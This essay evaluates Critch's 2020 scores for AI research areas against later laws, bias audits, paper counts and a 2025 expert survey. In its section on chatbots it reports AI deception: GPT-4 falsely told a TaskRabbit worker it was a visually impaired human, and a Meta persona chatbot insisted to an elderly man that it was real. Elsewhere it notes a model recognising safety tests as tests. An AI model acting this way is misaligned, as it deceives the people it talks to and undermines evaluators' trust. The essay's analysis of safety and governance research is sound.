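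The EU has at least started using its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

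An open letter that Uuk summarizes calls on the EU to develop ways to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties in this arrangement depend on what companies report about themselves. A regulator can require these reports without any research, but may need research to check whether they are true. Critch's argument for technical work on accountability now seems strongest for this kind of verification.

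### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The calculation is therefore much older than research on fairness in machine learning, and the city could have required it decades ago.

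Fairness research did show what such a number does not measure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. The tool selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified women.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 5% |
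| All applicants selected | 50% | 20% |

The tool treats men and women equally by the first two measures and very unequally by the last two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, which is on Critch's reading list. When the groups differ in how many people are qualified, an imperfect tool can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. The result shows that lawmakers have to choose which kind of fairness they want, but it doesn't make a demand for fairness feasible.

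New York City avoided that choice by setting no minimum ratio in its law. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

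The law needed a clearer definition of the tools it covers and an agency that looked for violations, and a better fairness algorithm would not have provided either. In Europe, data protection law was one obstacle to measuring bias, since a company can't compare how its software treats ethnic groups without information about ethnicity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has now extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

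Fairness research has probably influenced the law more by exposing problems than by solving them. Another commenter in 2020 suggested that technical work can create demands for governance as well as meet them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a good example. It tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and found that they were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Such findings gave lawmakers evidence they could cite for what had been a general worry about biased software.

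### Do chatbots pretend to be human?

Shah's 2020 prediction was that, within a decade, better training could almost entirely stop language systems from deceiving people into thinking they are human.

GPT-4 failed an early version of this test during METR's 2023 evaluation. It asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Two years later, Reuters reported that a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman had repeatedly assured a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was a real person, and had invited him to visit. He fell on the way and later died.

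Current systems can pass for people. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants talked to a person and a language model for five minutes and then decided which was the human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, but only 36% without the persona.

The difference suggests that the instructions matter a great deal. Ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually say they are AI when somebody sincerely asks, so training can produce the behavior Shah had in mind. On that narrow reading, his prediction is on track for 2030, but not if it covers every system people meet, because scammers and some legitimate companies want their chatbots to seem human.

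Lawmakers chose a simpler solution than Shah's. Since August, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company can comply by showing a line of text on the screen, regardless of what the model outputs. California had banned some deceptive bots in 2019, a year before Shah's prediction, so lawmakers did not have to wait for research to impose this requirement either.

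The EU also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and these marks do depend on technical work. More than 180 organizations have signed a code on how to add them. The marks won't stop a determined scammer, who can use a model that doesn't add them.

### Do the scores hold up?

Accountability deserves a 6 or 7, slightly less than the 8 Critch gave it. Governments can now demand documents, tests and corrections from companies that had almost no such duties in 2020. Much of what they can demand is based on capability tests, which concern the dangers Critch cared about most. The score shouldn't be higher, because most of the duties needed no research and the tests can mislead. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect result in Anthropic's usual tests partly because it could recognize them as tests.

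Fairness seems to deserve a 3 or 4 rather than a 6. Bias audits have little to do with extinction, and the best-known law on them has been weakly enforced. But Critch also valued the field for getting governments used to regulating AI, and he has a point. The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mainly covered uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. Concern about fairness therefore helped create the law that the EU now uses to ask OpenAI about escaped agents.

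### What would settle the question

The Illinois audits offer the best test of Holtman's objection. From 2028, each company could have two teams of auditors, one that sees only its documents and one that can also run its own tests on the models. If the first team found most of the serious faults, documentation would be enough and Critch would have overestimated the need for research. If the second team kept finding faults that the first had missed, the technical work would be worth much more than the laws' mostly procedural duties suggest.

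To find out why lawmakers drop demands, researchers could search legislative records for every duty that lawmakers removed from AI bills between 2020 and 2030 and sort the reasons opponents gave, such as cost, competition with China or technical impossibility. Critch's claim would look strong if opponents often cited impossibility and lawmakers restored the same duties soon after someone had shown how to fulfill them. The EU's next deadline is a small test of the claim. If the standards for high-risk systems are ready by December 2027 and the EU still postpones the rules, missing technical work was not the main obstacle.

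Shah's prediction is the easiest to check. In 2030, researchers could have volunteers hold long conversations with hundreds of chatbots, including companions and customer-service agents, and sincerely ask each one whether it is human. They should report the results for assistants with no persona separately from those for chatbots whose owners told them to pose as human. That would show whether any remaining deception comes from the limits of training or from what companies choose to sell.

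## The scores against later paper counts and expert opinion

Critch's forecasts of how neglected each area would be mostly match later counts of research papers, though the counts are only a rough check. His ranking of the areas by helpfulness gets almost no support from a 2025 survey of specialists, but the survey had few participants and asked a different question.

### Where the papers went

A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onward at the main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify whether it was about the safety of advanced AI. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as such and assigned each of them to one of 17 topics.

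The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 26 in 2020, when Critch published his ranking, and to 999 in 2026. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The conferences also grew more than fourfold, but if the share had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and an online archive for technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, then put each paper in the category that fit it best.

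| Area in the 2020 ranking | Neglect in 2020 and forecast for 2030 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Share of company safety papers, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6, falling to 2 | 657 | 24% (mechanistic only) |
| Preference learning | 1, falling to 0 | 457 (alignment training) | 39% (human feedback) |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 3, falling to 1 | 298 (adversarial robustness) | 13% |
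| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4, falling to 0 | 45 (multi-agent safety) | 0% |
| Agent foundations | 8, falling to 7 | 27 | No category |

Interpretability fits Critch's forecast well. Adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But interpretability's first place depends on how the count divides the topics. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards are separate topics, with 286 and 199 papers. Adding them to adversarial robustness gives 783 papers, more than interpretability's 657.

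The comparison is unfair to the score for multi-agent learning, which looks badly wrong, because most research on training agents together isn't about safety and so neither count includes it. Delaney and colleagues noticed papers on interactions between agents, particularly from DeepMind, but found none specifically about making those interactions safe. This is close to what Critch expected, since he thought the field would grow without becoming more civic-minded.

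Most of the growth came from outside specialized safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to a safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The search for these connections probably missed about a tenth of them, which is far too few to explain the change.

### Why volume is not the same as neglect

Critch's neglect score compares progress with need, but a count of papers measures neither. Two leading industrial teams moved away from complete explanations of their models despite the 657 papers on interpretability. The same count includes only 55 papers on tests of dangerous capabilities, although lawmakers now rely on such tests.

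*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, found that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. The number of papers on a topic may therefore not show whether its funding is growing or running out.

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety research. *AI safety*, a tally by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 articles with US authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly 100 times the conference count for those years. Part of the gap is because ETO searched far more than three conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that even under its broad definition, safety was a very small part of AI research through 2023.

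Much of the work never appears at a conference. The 2026 count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, so it would have excluded Critch's ranking. Arb Research's 2025 review of the field's research agendas did include blog posts, but Arb acknowledged that the review still mostly captured work on problems that researchers already know how to write a paper about. This limitation matters most for agent foundations, where researchers are often still trying to state the problem.

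Companies also keep some safety research private, because publishing a defense against misuse can help attackers get around it, and publishing a method that improves a product can help competitors. Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) points out that DeepMind's list of papers is not comparable with the blog posts on other companies' websites, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does.

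To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies to keep working on human feedback because it makes chatbots more helpful. They thought more speculative methods, such as debates between AI systems, would attract less investment because the benefits were years away. This supports Critch's view that preference learning would not lack commercial support, at least for methods that bring benefits soon.

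The analysis by Delaney and colleagues supports Critch less on interpretability. He had expected many companies to need it for their products, but Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the company's values and history more than general commercial incentives.

### What 53 specialists thought in 2025

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical topics in AI safety and security. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written papers on those topics, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the categories they knew about and rated each topic on two scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

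The first scale measured importance. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that solving a topic's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second scale measured tractability, or whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress.

Importance is the closer of the two to Critch's helpfulness score, but it differs in two ways. It covers disasters that kill 100 people, which are far less severe than the human extinction Critch was concerned with. The survey also asked people to assume that the research succeeds and is applied, whereas Critch tried to predict how people would use it. Somebody could therefore agree with him that companies will misuse multi-agent research and still give the topic a 5 for importance.

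The survey includes ratings for topics that at least roughly match seven of his ten areas. The table compares his scores with those ratings, using two ways of matching topics to areas. The broad match averages the ratings of all related topics. The narrow match differs for only two areas. For interpretability, it uses only the topic on validating and applying interpretability methods. For social choice, it uses only the topics on plural values and on conflicts between values, leaving out two on mechanism design (designing rules and incentives for groups).

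| Area | Critch's helpfulness score | Importance, broad match (rank) | Importance, narrow match (rank) | Raters per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 3.90 (2) | 4.38 (2) | 7–8 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 3.58 (5) | 4.25 (3) | 4–5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 3.20 (7) | 3.20 (7) | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 3.63 (4) | 3.63 (5) | 10–11 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4.39 (1) | 4.39 (1) | 5–7 |
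| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 3.70 (3) | 3.70 (4) | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 3.31 (6) | 3.31 (6) | 9–10 |

A rank correlation, the measure Ren and colleagues used to compare safety tests with capability, shows how well the two orders agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Critch's lowest two areas tie, so each gets the average of sixth and seventh place, 6.5. If a is an area's rank in his list and b is its rank in the survey, the average rank is 4 and the correlation is

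Σ(a − 4)(b − 4) / √(Σ(a − 4)² × Σ(b − 4)²)

For the broad match, the correlation is 0.5 / √(27.5 × 28), or about 0.02. For the narrow match, the numerator is 7 instead of 0.5, which gives about 0.25. With only seven areas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so neither figure is evidence that the specialists agreed with Critch's ranking.

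Almost all of the increase comes from social choice, because interpretability ranks second either way. The narrow match is also hard to justify, because it drops the topic whose description names social choice theory, and Critch explicitly counted mechanism design as part of the area. The five people who rated the dropped topic gave it an average of 2.80, slightly below neutral. The specialists seem to have cared more about conflicts between people's values than about the field Critch hoped would resolve them.

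Other reasonable choices lower the correlation. The broad match for preference learning includes AI feedback, better ways to elicit what people want, and a method for breaking tasks into parts that are easier to reward. Matching the area only to the elicitation topic raises its average to 3.60 and lowers the correlation to about −0.14.

The small samples also make the ranks fragile. Five of the seven areas have averages between 3.20 and 3.70 in the broad match. If one of the four robustness raters had scored every topic two points lower, robustness would have fallen from third place to joint last. People also rated the fields they worked in, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they favored their own topics.

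The largest disagreement is about multi-agent learning, which Critch scored 2 and which ranked first in the survey. The survey's topics in this area concern the safety of interacting agents, including how to detect collusion, and are much closer to the work he exempted from his criticism than to the field he scored. Without this area, the correlations rise to 0.23 and 0.55. Removing the area with the largest disagreement after seeing the result is not a fair test, but the increase suggests that some of the disagreement is about what "multi-agent learning" covers.

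The survey is more informative about preference learning, because nine or ten people rated each topic. They gave reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which companies already used, an average of 3.10 for importance. Debate between AI systems got 4.10, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use AI assistants to supervise a stronger system, got 4.00. Christiano and Irving developed RLHF as a step toward these kinds of methods. The ratings support both Critch's low opinion of the commercially useful part of the field and Christiano's reason for working on it.

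The specialists were also divided on interpretability. They rated validating and applying its methods 4.38, with unusually strong agreement, but gave the analysis of features and circuits only 3.43, with some of the strongest disagreement in the survey. They gave the lower rating before Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on complete explanations. Training models differently to make them easier to interpret, which is closer to what Critch had in mind in 2020, got 4.00 from five people.

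Fairness and accountability are missing from the comparison because no topic in either area got more than two ratings on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues thought this might be partly because so many participants were machine-learning academics. Without more ratings, the survey can't test the 8 that Critch gave accountability, one of his two highest scores.

### Agent foundations after MIRI's change of strategy

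Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with only a few researchers working on it. He didn't expect academic work to grow much by default, so he forecast that the area's neglect score would fall only from 8 to 7 by 2030.

MIRI then gave up most of this work. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when it moved most of its effort to a new engineering-heavy program. In December 2020, a month after Critch's post, MIRI said that this program had largely failed. In 2023, its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, because its leaders had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about persuading governments.

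The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision process, grant applications and a job search.

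One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new strategy. They argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that MIRI should use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards and regulation. Critch had similarly advised researchers in 2020 to apply agent foundations to accountability, fairness and social choice.

The area's neglect score should probably be 8 or 9 now, so Critch's forecast of a small fall looks too optimistic. The researchers planned to continue independently, and the count of 27 conference papers surely understates the field's output, since much of it is published elsewhere. But losing its most important team is a serious setback for such a small field.

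MIRI's reason for closing the team also shows a limit of neglect scores as career advice. Soares and Yudkowsky didn't conclude that other people had solved the problem, only that nobody was likely to solve it soon enough. If they are right, an area can be extremely neglected and still be a poor choice for somebody who wants to reduce the risk from systems that companies will build within a few years. The survey's participants were lukewarm about its prospects too. They gave its two topics, decision theory and embedded agency, 3.20 and 3.09 for tractability. (Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.)

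### Side effects and human-robot interaction

Side-effect minimization was a recognized part of safety research in 2019. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) listed side effects, reward hacking, preference learning and fairness as the four topics in specifying what a system should do. Side-effect minimization is not among the 105 topics in the 2025 survey or the 17 in the 2026 count.

Work on avoiding side effects has mostly moved to other headings. The survey had a topic on keeping agents aligned when their instructions are vague or change, and one of its two example papers was a 2020 study on avoiding side effects. Six people rated the topic's importance at 4.17 on average. Critch's helpfulness score of 4 looks a little low for the problem, although the general-purpose methods he was scoring seem to have attracted little separate attention.

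He expected the area to stay neglected because the law handles harm between several parties badly, and the paper counts are consistent with continued neglect. But the counts aren't enough to tell whether its neglect score fell by the one point he forecast, because researchers who limit the damage an agent does may now call their work monitoring or control.

There is even less evidence about human-robot interaction. Critch hoped that AI research would turn toward the field. He also thought people could learn a useful lesson from robots, since people can't consciously track everything a robot might do, just as society won't be able to track everything AI does. His main reservation was that some researchers used the field to study how machines can deceive people.

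The survey's closest topic, interaction and collaboration between people and AI, came last in the comparison, with a score of 3.20 from five raters. The topic on robot safety got too few ratings to report. Many people now work with AI systems, but mostly through text on a screen, so Critch may have been right that researchers should study human users more but wrong to expect robots to prompt this. His helpfulness score of 6 looks high, but five ratings of a related topic aren't enough to show that it was wrong.

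### What the 2020 list lacked

Critch didn't score most of the topics that ranked as most promising in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's average importance by its average tractability, for a maximum score of 25.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
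| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The exact order means little, since three or four people decided the top three places. The ratings for agent oversight and hidden abilities are more reliable because more people rated them and those people agreed unusually closely.

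Research on these topics is meant to find out what a model can do or is doing before it causes serious harm. Capability tests do this before release, and agent oversight does it during use, with software that records an agent's actions and flags the worrying ones. Oversight matters more when an agent works for hours without a person checking each step.

Critch had a reasonable excuse for leaving these areas out, since he scored only established research areas. In 2020, language models could do too little on their own for many people to study how to test or monitor them as agents. The early years of the conference count include almost no work on dangerous-capability tests, monitoring or deceptive models. The omission therefore shows a weakness of ranking existing fields more than bad judgment about any of these areas. A student who chose from the table in 2020 could still have missed some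 of the most useful work of the next five years.

The new topics still had few papers by 2026. The conference count includes 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests, 53 on monitoring and 9 on control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Delaney and colleagues put 11% of the company papers under safety evaluations and none under controlling untrusted AI. Companies may do much more of this work without publishing it.

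Outside researchers have a particular reason to work on capability tests, because companies have an incentive to make their own tests too easy. Companies benefit from tests that reassure customers and regulators, but a rigorous test may delay a product. Delaney and colleagues warned that paying an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve this, because a company can choose one whose tests are easier to pass. They wanted governments and philanthropists to support independent work even if companies already spent a lot on evaluations.

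The specialists also had reservations about the topics they rated highly. One worried that research on forecasting new abilities could help developers build those abilities sooner, the same objection Critch had made to alignment research. Others wanted agent monitoring to stay out of direct government control because it overlaps with surveillance. Another concern was that tests may work well for abilities researchers already suspect but miss those nobody has thought of.
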